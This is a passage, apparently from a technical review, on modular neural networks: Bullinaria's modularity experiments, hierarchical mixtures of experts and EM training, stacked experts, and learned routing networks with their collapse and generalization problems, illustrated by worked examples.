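The step size evolved separately for each rule, so the useful comparison is along each row. With plain squared error, a completely wrong output gets about a thirteenth of the correction that an undecided one gets, while with cross-entropy it gets about twice as much. Splitting the network helped under the two rules that barely correct the worst mistakes. Under the other two, the extra connections of an unsplit network helped more than protection from interference. Networks using these two rules also learned faster, even when Bullinaria forced them to be split, so the choice of rule mattered more than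 the design.

He then let the training rule, a mixture of squared error and cross-entropy, evolve along with the design. The rule became almost pure cross-entropy, and the networks were again not split into modules. This held for every size he tried, from nine hidden units to 1,000. He also cites a 2002 study by Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint, in which pressure for fast learning favoured modules under squared error but not under cross-entropy.

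In *The Evolution of Gated Sub-Networks and Modularity in the Human Brain*, Bullinaria extended the comparison to mixtures of experts, which are hard to set up without a built-in bias towards modules. Once he removed that bias and let the settings evolve, the two error functions again led to different designs. This weakens the case that using competing experts is a generally better way to learn the tasks.

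Split networks regained their advantage when connections were scarce. Bullinaria limited the share of possible connections a network could have, and below one half the evolved networks were almost entirely split, even with the best training rule. A fully split network uses half of the possible hidden-to-output connections, since each hidden unit feeds nine of the 18 outputs. Below that limit some connections have to go anyway, and the network performs best without those that mix the tasks. Bullinaria offers this as a reason for modules in brains, where far fewer than half of the possible connections exist. It is less relevant to artificial networks whose designers can use full connections.

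### Tests on new inputs

Bullinaria did test one kind of generalization, though not with the retinal images. A network received two numbers, which could be measurements of an animal, and had to classify the animal in two ways, such as by whether it was edible and whether it was dangerous. New cases arrived in blocks of 400, and the network was tested on each case before training on it. The score was the number of blocks before the network got a whole block right.

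With full connections, an unsplit network was best for one pair of tasks and a split network for another. The result depended on how much the two classifications overlapped, how hard each was and how many classes there were. Bullinaria could not find a general rule. The test cases came from the same range as the training cases, with no region or combination left out, so this tested ordinary generalization.

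The "what" and "where" experiments used no new images. Rueckl and colleagues, Di Ferdinando and colleagues, and Bullinaria trained their networks on all 81 pairs of object and position. In his fullest study, Bullinaria scored each network by how soon it classified all 81 correctly. Jacobs and Jordan used the same nine objects and nine positions and report no test on a withheld pair. The experiments therefore show task decomposition but did not test combinatorial generalization.

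A split network would not necessarily pass such a test. Suppose training leaves out the plus sign at the bottom right. The "where" part could still locate it, because counting lit cells inside and outside a block works for any object that fills the block from edge to edge. The "what" part would have more trouble, because it has learned to recognize the plus sign from other cells, and the training objects at the bottom right all required other answers. Removing the "where" task from its hidden units stops that task from interfering, but it doesn't make those units ignore position. A convolutional network has much of that ability built in, because it applies the same small set of weights all over the image.

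Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026), in *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, ran a modern version of the experiment with convolutional networks. They trained networks on about 150,000 images of roughly 450 objects to name an object's category and predict where a hand should grasp it. One network had shared early layers and separate later layers for the two tasks. The other had matched capacity but shared all its layers.

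The tests used new viewpoints, new objects from familiar categories, and entirely new categories. In all three, the split network reached a set level of grasping performance in significantly fewer epochs than the unsplit network, with no loss in categorization. Both networks eventually improved more at grasping than a network trained on grasping alone when the viewpoints or objects were new, but only the split network did so when the categories were new. These results support the claim that separation can improve generalization better than the 1989 study does, and they favour a partial split, since the early layers served both tasks. But each test introduced an unfamiliar viewpoint, object or category, so none tested combinatorial generalization, which requires familiar ones in pairings left out of training.

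## What did a hierarchy of gates add?

In the mixtures described so far, a single gate weighs all the experts at once. Jordan and Jacobs, two of the designers of the 1991 system, soon turned it into a tree. In *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, they reason that if dividing the whole range of inputs among experts helps, dividing each expert's share should help too, so each expert should itself consist of competing sub-experts. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) simplified the parts of this tree and gave it a much faster training method.

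### Simple experts under a tree of gates

A hierarchical mixture of experts is a tree with a gate at each branching point and an expert at each leaf. Every gate and every expert receives the whole input.

```
                      top gate
                0.8 /          \ 0.2
              gate 1            gate 2
         0.75 /   \ 0.25     0.5 /   \ 0.5
       expert    expert     expert    expert
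        1,1       1,2        2,1       2,2
```

Each expert is linear, meaning that it outputs a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. On its own it can fit only a straight line or a flat surface. If the top gate gives branch *i* the weight *g*ᵢ, and the gate on that branch gives expert *j* the weight *g*ⱼ|ᵢ, the answer of a two-level tree is

*μ* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ Σⱼ *g*ⱼ|ᵢ *μ*ᵢⱼ

where *μ*ᵢⱼ is the output of expert *j* on branch *i*.

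Each gate computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each branch and turns these scores into branch weights with the 1991 formula. With two branches, the first gets the weight 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*·*x*)), where *u* is the difference between the gate's two sets of coefficients. The branches count equally where *u*·*x* = 0, a straight boundary that can lie at any angle. Away from the boundary one branch dominates, and the larger *u* is, the more sharply the balance changes. If *u* is zero at every gate, the tree is a fixed average of linear functions, so it is linear too.

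Statisticians already had methods that fitted simple functions in nested regions. The best known, CART (classification and regression trees), puts every data point in exactly one region, whereas the tree of gates lets a point near a boundary belong partly to both sides.

Each level also has its own responsibilities. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the height, at the right answer, of a bell curve centred on the expert's output. Then

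*h*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ Σⱼ *g*ⱼ|ᵢ *P*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *g*ₖ Σⱼ *g*ⱼ|ₖ *P*ₖⱼ

*h*ⱼ|ᵢ = *g*ⱼ|ᵢ *P*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *g*ₖ|ᵢ *P*ᵢₖ

The first is the probability that the answer came from branch *i*, and the second is the probability that it came from expert *j* if it came from that branch. Their product is the expert's own responsibility, *h*ᵢⱼ. For the gate weights in the picture and a right answer of 10, the experts might compare as follows:

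| expert | output | weight from the gates | responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,1** | 9 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.740 |
| **1,2** | 12 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.055 |
| **2,1** | 10 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.203 |
| **2,2** | 13 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.002 |

Expert 2,1 is exactly right, yet expert 1,1 has over three times its responsibility because the top gate gives branch 1 more weight. If the top gate gave branch 2 a weight of only 0.001, expert 2,1's responsibility would be about 0.001, and it would learn almost nothing from a case that suits it perfectly. Jordan and Jacobs note that a gate high in the tree can "pinch off" a branch and make every weight below it useless. A single gate can therefore cut off half the tree, whereas the unused experts in the vowel studies lost their training signal one at a time.

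Experts on the same branch also learn similar things at first and diverge later, because each expert's update includes its branch's responsibility *h*ᵢ. *Hierarchies of adaptive experts* illustrates this grouping with 200 descriptions of maple, poplar, oak and birch leaves. Two branches with two experts each had to reproduce the descriptions through a narrow bottleneck. Each expert specialized in one species, with maple and oak on one branch and poplar and birch on the other. In these data, maple and oak leaves have smooth edges, while poplar and birch leaves have toothed or scalloped edges and rounded bases.

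The experts specialized by species, and each species is a bundle of features. The poplar and birch experts each had to learn "rounded base" because no single expert handled that feature wherever it occurred.

### Expectation-maximization

The first tree of gates was trained with gradient steps, like the 1991 mixture. Jordan and Xu (1993), in *Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures*, concede that gradient training of these systems was not significantly faster than training ordinary multi-layer networks. Their remark also covers the 1991 system, so there is further reason to doubt that its twofold speed advantage on a four-vowel task holds generally.

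The faster method is expectation-maximization (EM), a general statistical technique for problems with missing information. What is missing here is a record of which expert produced each answer. With that record, training would split into separate, easy problems, because one could fit each expert to its own cases and train each gate to sort cases by branch. EM uses probabilities in place of the missing record:

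1. Keep all the weights fixed and compute the responsibilities for every training case.
2. Refit each expert by weighted least squares. This means choosing the expert's weights to minimize the sum of *h*ᵢⱼ(*d* − *μ*ᵢⱼ)² over all cases, where *d* is the right answer.
3. Refit each gate so that its outputs match the responsibilities as closely as possible. For a lower gate, each case counts in proportion to the responsibility of its branch.
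4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

A standard formula gives the best weights for a linear expert in one step, without a learning rate. The gates have no such formula and need several corrections per round. As a shortcut, Jordan and Jacobs also tried using least squares to fit the gates' scores to the logarithms of the responsibilities.

### One round by hand

Suppose the training data are four points on the V-shaped graph of *y* = |*x*|. Experts A and B are lines through the origin, with outputs *ax* and *bx*. The best single line of this kind has a slope of 0 and misses every point. The slopes start at *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.5. The gate gives A the weight 1 / (1 + exp(*vx*)), and *v* starts at 0, so both experts begin with equal weight everywhere.

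| *x* | right answer | A is off by | B is off by | A's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.982 |
| **−1** | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.731 |
| **1** | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.018 |

Weighted least squares gives A the slope Σ*hxy* / Σ*hx*² = −4.32 / 5.00 = −0.864. By symmetry, B's slope becomes 0.864. The gate best matches the responsibilities at *v* ≈ 1.42, which gives A a weight of 0.94 at *x* = −2 and 0.81 at *x* = −1.

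After this round, the mixture error summed over the four points falls from 3.36 to 0.56. In the second round, A's responsibility at *x* = −1 rises to 0.96 and the slopes reach −0.983 and 0.983, close to the correct −1 and 1.

The result depends on the experts' starting slopes. If these were equal, every responsibility would be 0.5, both slopes would become 0, and later rounds would change nothing.

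### What Jordan and Xu proved

A full round of EM never raises the mixture error, which follows from a general result that statisticians proved in 1977. Jordan and Xu analysed a version in which each gate takes one step per round. They first showed that every update is in a direction that increases the log-likelihood, which is the mixture error with its sign reversed. With a suitable learning rate, training therefore approaches a local maximum or a saddle point. The two flat lines in the last example are a saddle point, because moving the slopes apart would improve the fit.

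Their second result concerns speed. If *l*\* is the log-likelihood at a local maximum and *l*ₖ is its value after *k* rounds, then

*l*\* − *l*ₖ ≤ *r*ᵏ (*l*\* − *l*₀)

for some constant *r* below 1. This is called linear convergence. If *r* were 0.5, ten rounds would close all but a thousandth of the gap. Jordan and Xu extended the result to trees of any depth.

The proof assumes that a mixture of the same form generated the data, that there are enough data, and that training starts in a region around the maximum where the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction. In *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM*, Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi (2024) doubt that this last condition generally holds, even close to a maximum. They prove linear convergence under a weaker condition by treating EM as a gradient method that measures the size of a step by the change in the model's probabilities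 rather than in its weights. Their result still depends on a good starting point, and neither proof guarantees that the nearest maximum is the best one.

In practice, EM was fast on small problems. Jordan and Xu generated 1,000 noisy points from two line segments, and the log-likelihood settled after 19 rounds of EM. In their experiments, gradient training was generally 10 to 100 times slower. Fruytier and colleagues also found EM faster and more accurate than gradient descent on artificial data and small image datasets.

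Other work changed the gate formula. *An Alternative Model for Mixtures of Experts* (Xu, Jordan and Hinton, 1994) used one that removes the need to choose a step size. *On Expert Estimation in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Han and colleagues, 2024) proved that using the usual formula at either level of a two-level tree slows the estimation of the experts. The gate's weights and the experts' weights can partly compensate for each other, which makes both harder to estimate. Scoring each branch by the input's distance from a learned centre, at both levels, removes this problem.

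### The robot arm

Jordan and Jacobs tested the tree on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The 12 inputs were the position, velocity and torque (turning force) of each joint, and the four outputs were the joints' accelerations. They used 15,000 training points and 5,000 test points. The tree had four levels, with 16 experts and 15 gates. They compared it with a monolithic network with 60 hidden units, trained by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a layered network. Each system had just over 1,000 weights.

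Relative error is a system's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average acceleration. Batch training changes the weights once per epoch, while on-line training changes them after every case.

| system | training | relative error | epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **single linear function** | batch | 0.31 | 1 |
| **monolithic network** | batch | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| **tree, EM** | batch | 0.10 | 35 |
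| **tree, EM with the gate shortcut** | batch | 0.12 | 39 |
| **monolithic network** | on-line | 0.08 | 63 |
| **tree, EM with the gate shortcut** | on-line | 0.12 | 2 |
| **tree, gradient steps** | on-line | 0.15 | 104 |

CART reached 0.17 with boundaries parallel to the axes and 0.13 with slanted ones.

In batch training, five of the network's ten runs failed to reach a reasonable error and are excluded from its averages. All ten runs of each tree succeeded. The network's lead of 0.01 over the better tree means little because it is smaller than the network's standard error of 0.013. In on-line training, the network had no failures and was more accurate by 0.04, several times the standard error of either system, but it needed about 30 times as many epochs as the tree.

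Measuring training time in epochs somewhat overstates the tree's advantage, because each round of EM solves 31 separate fitting problems. All the errors are also slightly too low, because Jordan and Jacobs used the test points to decide when to stop training.

The last row of the table matters most for judging modularity. When trained with gradient steps, the same tree was slower and less accurate than the monolithic network. Dividing the task among modules sped up learning only because it made the experts simple enough to refit by formula.

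Jordan and Jacobs also compared trees of different shapes. A single gate over 32 experts gave significantly different results from the trees, while trees with three, five and six levels differed less from one another. Jordan and Xu add that hierarchical mixtures usually converge faster than one-level mixtures.

### The cost of dividing the data

Giving each region its own expert also leaves each expert with fewer data points to train on. Jordan and Jacobs explain this drawback in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a model is too simple, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Variance is how much the fitted model would change with a different sample. Dividing the data usually lowers bias but raises variance.

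Splitting the data can sharply increase the variance of a fitted slope. When one fits a line to points with noise of variance *σ*², the slope has variance *σ*² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)², where *x̄* is the average of the *x* values. For eight points at −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this is *σ*²/60. For the four negative points alone, it is *σ*²/5, which is 12 times as large. Points far from the average constrain the slope most, and the four remaining points lie closer to their own average.

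Soft boundaries reduce the harm. Suppose the left-hand expert also gives the point at 1 a weight of 0.3 and the point at 2 a weight of 0.1. The variance of its slope falls from *σ*²/5 to about *σ*²/16. If those two points follow a different line, including them adds some bias.

This protection weakens during training. In the robot experiment, most responsibilities started near 0.5 and ended near 0 or 1, and the upper gates tended to sharpen before the lower ones. Each boundary that sharpens gives the tree more freedom to fit noise, so Jordan and Jacobs recommend stopping early. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, Bishop and Svensén (2012) say that the usual way of fitting the tree is prone to severe overfitting and offers no natural way to choose the tree's size. They replaced it with a method that averages over many possible weights.

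In *Constructive Algorithms for Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts*, Waterhouse and Robinson sped up training by ignoring any path to which the gates gave too little weight. On a task with two interlocking spirals, this cut training time from over 4,000 seconds to 155. But when they ignored too many paths, some parts of the tree received too few cases to give reliable estimates, and training could become unstable.

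Blending the experts can offset some of the variance. Jacobs (1997), in *Bias/Variance Analyses of Mixtures-of-Experts Architectures*, showed that the experts in a mixture are biased and that their estimates are negatively correlated, so when one is too high another tends to be too low. If two estimates each have a variance of 4, their average has a variance of 2 when they are independent, but only 1 when their covariance is −2. Blending helps mainly near the boundaries, where more than one expert has substantial weight.

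The number of regions needed can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, derive a worst-case guarantee for experts that each output a constant. With *M* experts, one active at a time, and *d* inputs, the guaranteed error is proportional to 1/⌊*M*^(1/*d*)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Halving the guaranteed error of a single expert takes two experts when there is one input, but 2¹² = 4,096 when there are 12, as in the robot task. Real tasks can be much easier than the worst case, and 16 linear experts cut the robot error from 0.31 to 0.10. Still, a system that covers the input space region by region needs data in every region.

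Each region's expert also has to relearn any pattern that holds everywhere. A shared expert, which runs on every input, can learn such a pattern once and leave only the local differences to the other experts, as He and colleagues show.

### A leaf with a missing combination

A variation on the grid of colours and shapes shows how this affects new combinations. The inputs are six switches, one for each colour and one for each shape. Green and blue still add the shape's value to the colour's value, but red now subtracts it. A red square is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 and a red circle 10 − 2 = 8. Training never includes a red triangle, but the training data show that red subtracts and that a triangle is worth 3, so a red triangle is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

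No single linear expert fits these data, so a tree can fit them better by separating red from the other colours. It then fails, as one expert per colour did on the original grid, because the red expert has no red triangles to learn from. If the boundary is soft, green and blue triangles can influence the red expert slightly, but they follow the adding rule and pull its answer in the wrong direction. Further branching would only leave each expert with fewer examples.

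The published experiments did not test for this failure. Jordan and Jacobs generated the robot data to measure how quickly and accurately a system could fit a complicated function, and they withheld no combination of positions, velocities and torques.

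## How do stacked and chained modules produce combinations?

A stack arranges experts in layers, with a gate at each layer, and any expert in one layer can feed any expert in the next. It therefore lacks the separate branches that kept the tree's red expert from learning about triangles.

### Sixteen routes from eight experts

```
Stack with four layers of two experts

          +-> 1a -+   +-> 2a -+   +-> 3a -+   +-> 4a -+
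 input ---+       +---+       +---+       +---+       +--> answer
          +-> 1b -+   +-> 2b -+   +-> 3b -+   +-> 4b -+
```

If each gate picks one expert, this stack has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 routes. A binary tree with four levels of gates also has 16 outcomes, but it needs a separate expert for each outcome.

| | tree, 4 levels | stack, 4 layers | tree, 10 levels | stack, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
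| **experts** | 16 | 8 | 1,024 | 20 |
| **routes** | 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| **routes through each expert** | 1 | 8 | 1 | 512 |

The last row shows why we might hope for new combinations. Expert 2a is on eight routes, so an example that takes any one of them trains it, and what it learns is available on the other seven. An expert in the tree, by contrast, learns almost entirely from examples that reach its own leaf.

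Suppose each expert in the stack adds a fixed number to its input. The "a" experts add 0, and the "b" experts add 1, 2, 4 and 8. Training covers only five of the 16 routes. The route through all four "a" experts gives 0, and the four routes that replace a single "a" with a "b" give 1, 2, 4 and 8. Any stack of adding experts that fits these five totals must give 15 on the route through all four "b" experts, and the other ten totals are fixed too. In a tree that stores one number per leaf, the same training would set five leaves and leave the other 11 undetermined.

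*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of how networks learn to encode their inputs, makes the same argument for neural networks in general. In a decision tree, each region of the input space has its own weights, so the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of weights. In a layered network, dissimilar inputs can use the same weights, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. If fewer weights can represent a function, learning it should take fewer examples.

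The saving limits what the network can produce, because the eight adding experts can only give totals that follow the adding pattern, whereas a tree can store 16 unrelated numbers. Reuse therefore helps when the task consists of repeated parts.

Wang and E (2025), in *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks*, proved this as a theorem. They consider functions whose input has *L* parts, each falling into one of *E* regions. A separate small function handles each region of each part, so *EL* small functions produce *E*ᴸ combinations. In their example, one part of the input is a branch of mathematics (geometry, algebra or analysis) and the other is a language (English, French or German). Six skills then cover nine tasks, such as solving a geometry problem written in French.

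A stack of 2*L* layers with *E* experts each can provably approximate all *E*ᴸ combinations. It needs two layers per part because the usual gate only computes weighted sums, which can't trace the curved boundaries between regions. The first layer of each pair prepares the gate's input, and the experts in the second carry out that part's computation. The nine mathematics tasks would need 12 experts, more than one per task. The design saves experts only at larger sizes, such as five parts, where 30 experts cover 243 combinations.

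Wang and E also trained small systems on a function with nine pieces, built from six simpler functions. One system had two layers of three experts each, and the other had a single layer of six. With 16 hidden units per expert, their test errors were almost the same. With 128, the two-layer system's error was about 18 times lower. Training can therefore exploit the structure in at least one small case. However, the function had exactly the form that suits a stack, and Wang and E report no test with one of the nine pieces left out. They prove that suitable weights exist but leave open whether training generally finds them.

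### Position in one layer, digit in the next

*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, 2013), an earlier paper, gives a better idea of what a stack learns when nobody assigns the specialties. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and shifted each image at random by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. The system had to name the digit and received no label for the position.

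It had two layers of four experts, which gives 16 pairings. The gates used soft routing:

*z*₁ = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *f*ᵢ(*x*)

*z*₂ = Σⱼ *g*′ⱼ(*z*₁) *f*′ⱼ(*z*₁)

Here *x* is the image, *f* and *f*′ are the experts of the first and second layers, and *g* and *g*′ are the weights from the two gates. A final layer turned *z*₂ into one of ten digits. The second layer's gate and experts received only *z*₁, the first layer's blended output, whereas every gate and expert in a tree receives the original input.

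With ordinary training, the experts that did best on the first few images came to receive most of the gate weight. To prevent this, Eigen and colleagues set an expert's weight to zero whenever that expert's running total of gate weight rose too far above the average. They lifted this restriction for a final phase of training.

The two layers then specialized almost perfectly. On average, the first gate's weights depended on the digit's position and hardly at all on its identity, and the second gate's weights did the reverse. Digits that are easy to confuse, such as 3 and 5, tended to go to the same second-layer expert. In the "what" and "where" experiments of 1989 to 1991, the training labels included both the object and its position. Here the labels included only the digit, but the first layer still specialized by position, presumably because handling position first makes the digit easier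 to recognize.

The division did little for accuracy. Eigen and colleagues compared the stack with a version that had only one expert in the second layer, and with an ordinary network that had as many weights as the stack. The figures are percentages of test images misclassified:

| hidden units per expert (first layer, second layer) | stack | one second-layer expert | ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
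| **100, 100** | 1.42 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| **100, 20** | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| **100, 20, smaller second gate** | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| **50, 20** | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.67 |

The ordinary network beat the stack in three rows and nearly tied it in the fourth. Replacing the four digit experts with one improved the results in two rows and worsened them in two. On a set of about a million speech samples, a stack with four experts in the first layer and 16 in the second used all 64 pairings, and the choice in the second layer depended little on the choice in the first. Its test error was 55 per cent, the same as with a single second-layer expert.

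So a stack can learn two real factors of the data in separate layers and still be no more accurate than a monolithic network. This isn't surprising here, because the shifts were random. Any digit could appear in any position during training, and a network trained on every combination gains less from building them from parts. If stacking has an advantage, it should appear when training leaves out some combinations, such as every 7 in the lower left corner, but Eigen and colleagues did not test this.

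### Evolved routes

The 2013 stack always blended its 16 pairings. Hard routing instead uses one route at a time, so it needs a way to choose that route. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) used simulated evolution. In its digit experiments, the network had three layers of ten modules. A route could include up to three modules per layer, and the network summed their outputs. The program briefly trained two randomly chosen routes, then overwrote the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. After the first task, it froze the weights on the best route, reset all other weights and evolved new routes for a second task. The new routes could include the frozen modules.

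With a newly learned route, learning to distinguish a second pair of digits took 167 rounds on average, against 195 for a fixed route trained from scratch and 229 for a fixed route that had already learned the first pair. On Atari video games, earlier training on another game sped up learning by a factor of 1.33 on average, compared with 1.16 when the old route continued training. In the digit experiments, Fernando and colleagues found no correlation between the speed-up and the number of old modules in the new routes, and they suggest that the benefit came partly from learning when new routes should not overlap with old ones.

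### The routing network of 2018

Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2018) replaced evolution with a router that learns from rewards. Their routing network works as follows:

1. The router receives the current value *v*, which is at first the input itself, along with the task label and the number of the step.
2. It picks one of the modules, or an action called PASS.
3. If it picked a module, that module's output becomes the new *v*. PASS leaves *v* as it is.
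4. The router repeats this for a fixed number of steps, *d*. The last *v* goes on to produce the answer.

For example, if one module doubles its input and another adds 3, the choices "double, PASS, add 3" turn 4 into 8, leave it at 8, and then turn it into 11. PASS allows an easy input to go through fewer modules.

With *N* modules and *d* steps, there are *N*ᵈ full-length routes. Two modules and three steps give eight, and PASS adds seven shorter routes, including the one that returns the input unchanged. If each step has its own set of modules, the result is a stack with hard routing.

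Training has to adjust the modules and the router together. Once the router has fixed a route, the modules on it form an ordinary network that backpropagation can train. The router is harder to train because backpropagation relies on how small changes affect the error, and the router's choices are all-or-nothing. Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and makes the ones that earn more reward more probable. The reward is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, so a route that is right 70 per cent of the time averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time averages 0.2.

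This reward arrives only at the end, so a good first choice can lose reward because of a bad third one. The value of a choice also changes as the modules learn. Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) point out that the best route depends on the modules' weights and the best weights depend on the routes, so each has to be learned while the other is changing.

### One agent per task

One design uses a single decision-maker, or agent, to route the inputs of every task. In the 2018 experiments, such an agent tended to send all the tasks through only one or two modules, which makes the routing network nearly monolithic. The better design gave each task its own agent, with each agent choosing separately from the same set of modules.

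Separate agents can still interfere with one another. If the agent for fish pictures starts using module 3, training on those pictures changes the module's weights, which makes the module better or worse for the agent for tree pictures. Abdallah and Lesser (2014), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, describe the same problem in games. A player's first action might earn 10 and its second 8, but later they might earn 7 and 9 because another player has changed strategy.

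Their method, the weighted policy learner, was the one Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer adopted. Let π(*a*) be the probability that an agent picks action *a*. The agent estimates how its expected reward would change if π(*a*) rose, and shifts π(*a*) in the direction that helps. The method multiplies an upward shift by 1 − π(*a*) and a downward shift by π(*a*). If the unweighted shift is 0.1 in either direction, the results are:

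| current probability of the module | shift if it should rise | shift if it should fall |
|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| **0.5** | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| **0.1** | +0.09 | −0.01 |

A small correction then makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. An agent's favourite module gains probability slowly and loses it quickly, while a neglected module does the opposite. This slows the agent's commitment to one module while the modules are still changing. (The main text of the 2018 paper prints the two weights the wrong way round, but its appendix has them right.)

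Abdallah and Lesser found that agents using this rule converged in standard two-player games, including one on which earlier methods had failed, and that the rule performed well with 100 agents learning at once. They could not prove that it always converges, so they relied on numerical solutions of the equations. The rule is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choices. Such an equilibrium may not be the best way to share modules. Two tasks might both benefit from a common module once it had trained on both, but if neither gains by switching first, they will keep using separate modules.

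### Twenty tasks from CIFAR-100

The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of things in 20 groups, such as fish or trees. Each group was a separate task, in which the system had to tell the group's five kinds apart. The strongest competitor was the cross-stitch network, which has a separate network for every task and, at each layer, feeds each network a learned blend of all their outputs. With this soft sharing, each new task adds another network to the blend. The routing network runs only one route per image, so training takes nearly the same amount of computation per task as the number of tasks grows.

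The routing network's accuracy was 7 per cent better than the cross-stitch network's, and it reached the cross-stitch network's accuracy in 5.6 hours of training instead of 38. It also did better than cross-stitch networks, and than networks in which all tasks share the same layers, on tasks made from MNIST and from mini-ImageNet (a small selection from a large photograph collection).

These are good results for sharing modules by hard choices, but they depend on some help from the designers. The router used the task label to choose an agent, so the system never had to discover where one task ended and another began. The task specifier gave the "what" and "where" mixtures the same help. Later results for learned routing have been mixed. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, report that modular models with learned routes often do worse than monolithic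 networks with the same number of weights and modular models whose routes follow a fixed rule.

In one trained network, the router spread the tasks over seven modules at the first step, four at the second and five at the third. Since seven modules led into four, at least two tasks that used different modules at the first step must have used the same one at the second. The router had therefore learned a kind of sharing that is possible in a stack but not in a tree, where branches never rejoin after they separate.

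### Possible routes and trained routes

Seven, four and five modules allow 7 × 4 × 5 = 140 routes. If each agent settled on one route, the tasks used at most 20 of them, and the accuracy figures don't cover the other 120 or more. The test images were new, but each came from a task that its agent had already trained on, so the experiments measured how well trained tasks can share modules.

Rosenbaum and colleagues later described the general aim as learning modules and routes together "with the goal of solving new tasks". The 2018 design makes this difficult because it uses one agent per task, so a new task has no agent to choose its route. Someone would have to train another agent on examples of the new task, which would show how quickly the system learns that task, as PathNet's results do, rather than whether it can already perform it.

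In PathNet, possible routes outnumbered trials by an even wider margin. Choosing three of ten modules in each of three layers gives 120³, or about 1.7 million, possible routes. At two routes per round, 167 rounds make 334 trials.

*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later language model that has no untrained routes. The model is built from shared modules, each made of several consecutive layers, so that computers in distant places can train it with little communication. In the paper's simplest illustration, six modules arranged in two levels of three give nine routes. The full model has 256 routes. Before training begins, a router reads the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document and assigns the document to one route. Each route trains on its own share of the documents, and every few hundred steps the computers average their copies of any module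 they have in common. With 150 million weights per route, the model matched a monolithic model with 1.3 billion weights and took 45 per cent less time to train. Because every route had its own training data, this result does not show whether untrained routes would work.

A small example shows how an untrained route can fail even when every module on it works perfectly. Suppose a system reads a number in English or French and then either adds 3 or subtracts 1. It has one module for each language and one for each operation, and training covers only English addition and French subtraction:

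| module | what it learned to do |
|---|---|
| **English** | read the number and pass on twice its value |
| **French** | read the number and pass on ten times its value |
| **add** | halve what it receives, then add 3 |
| **subtract** | divide what it receives by ten, then subtract 1 |

Both trained routes always give the right answer. The English module turns "five" into 10, which the adding module turns into 8, while the French module turns "cinq" into 50, which the subtracting module turns into 4. But if the router correctly picks the English and subtracting modules for "five", the answer is 10/10 − 1 = 0 instead of 4. The modules have the right specialties, but they never learned a common format because no training example required one.

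Including English subtraction in the training data would help. The subtracting module could not tell an English 5 from a French 1, since both would arrive as 10, so training would have to make the two language modules use the same format. French addition, the only untrained route, would then work too. Real modules, however, usually pass on hundreds of numbers, which can easily carry a trace of the module they came from. The subtracting module could use that trace to learn both formats, and the adding module, which has only received the English format, would still get French addition wrong.

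## Why do learned routers collapse or overfit?

An untrained route can fail even when its modules are perfect, and in practice the modules start out random. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe two opposite ways routing can fail. The router may collapse, sending nearly all inputs through one or two modules, which leaves little to combine. Or it may overfit, giving small groups of inputs their own routes, which fit the training data but generalize poorly.

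### A circular problem

At the start of training, a router has no basis for matching inputs to modules, because no module has specialized yet. The modules can't specialize while the router chooses at random, because they all receive the same mixture of inputs. Rosenbaum and colleagues have seen training sometimes never stabilize, leaving the network no better than random guessing.

*Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the limiting case in which two experts are identical, so the error contains no information about how to route until small random differences distinguish them.

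One remedy is to let either the modules or the router settle first. Rosenbaum and colleagues recommended slowing down the router in 2019, but *Dynamic Composition of Functions for Modular Learning* (Rosenbaum, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion after testing router learning rates from 0.03 to 10 times the modules' rate. It recommended that the router learn at least as fast as the modules, since slower routers delayed learning and could reduce accuracy. This suggests that the modules should stabilize first, with a router quick enough to follow them. However, the routers in these tests had task labels or a learned grouping of the inputs, so the advice may not be enough for a router without either.

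### From an early lead to module collapse

Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate module collapse with data that lie on two lines and three modules that can each learn one line. Suppose, for example, that half the points lie on a line with slope 1 and half on a line with slope 3, and that the router can tell the two kinds apart. The errors below are for an input of 1.

| module | starting slope | error on slope-1 points | error on slope-3 points |
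|---|---|---|---|
| **green** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **red** | −2 | 3 | 5 |
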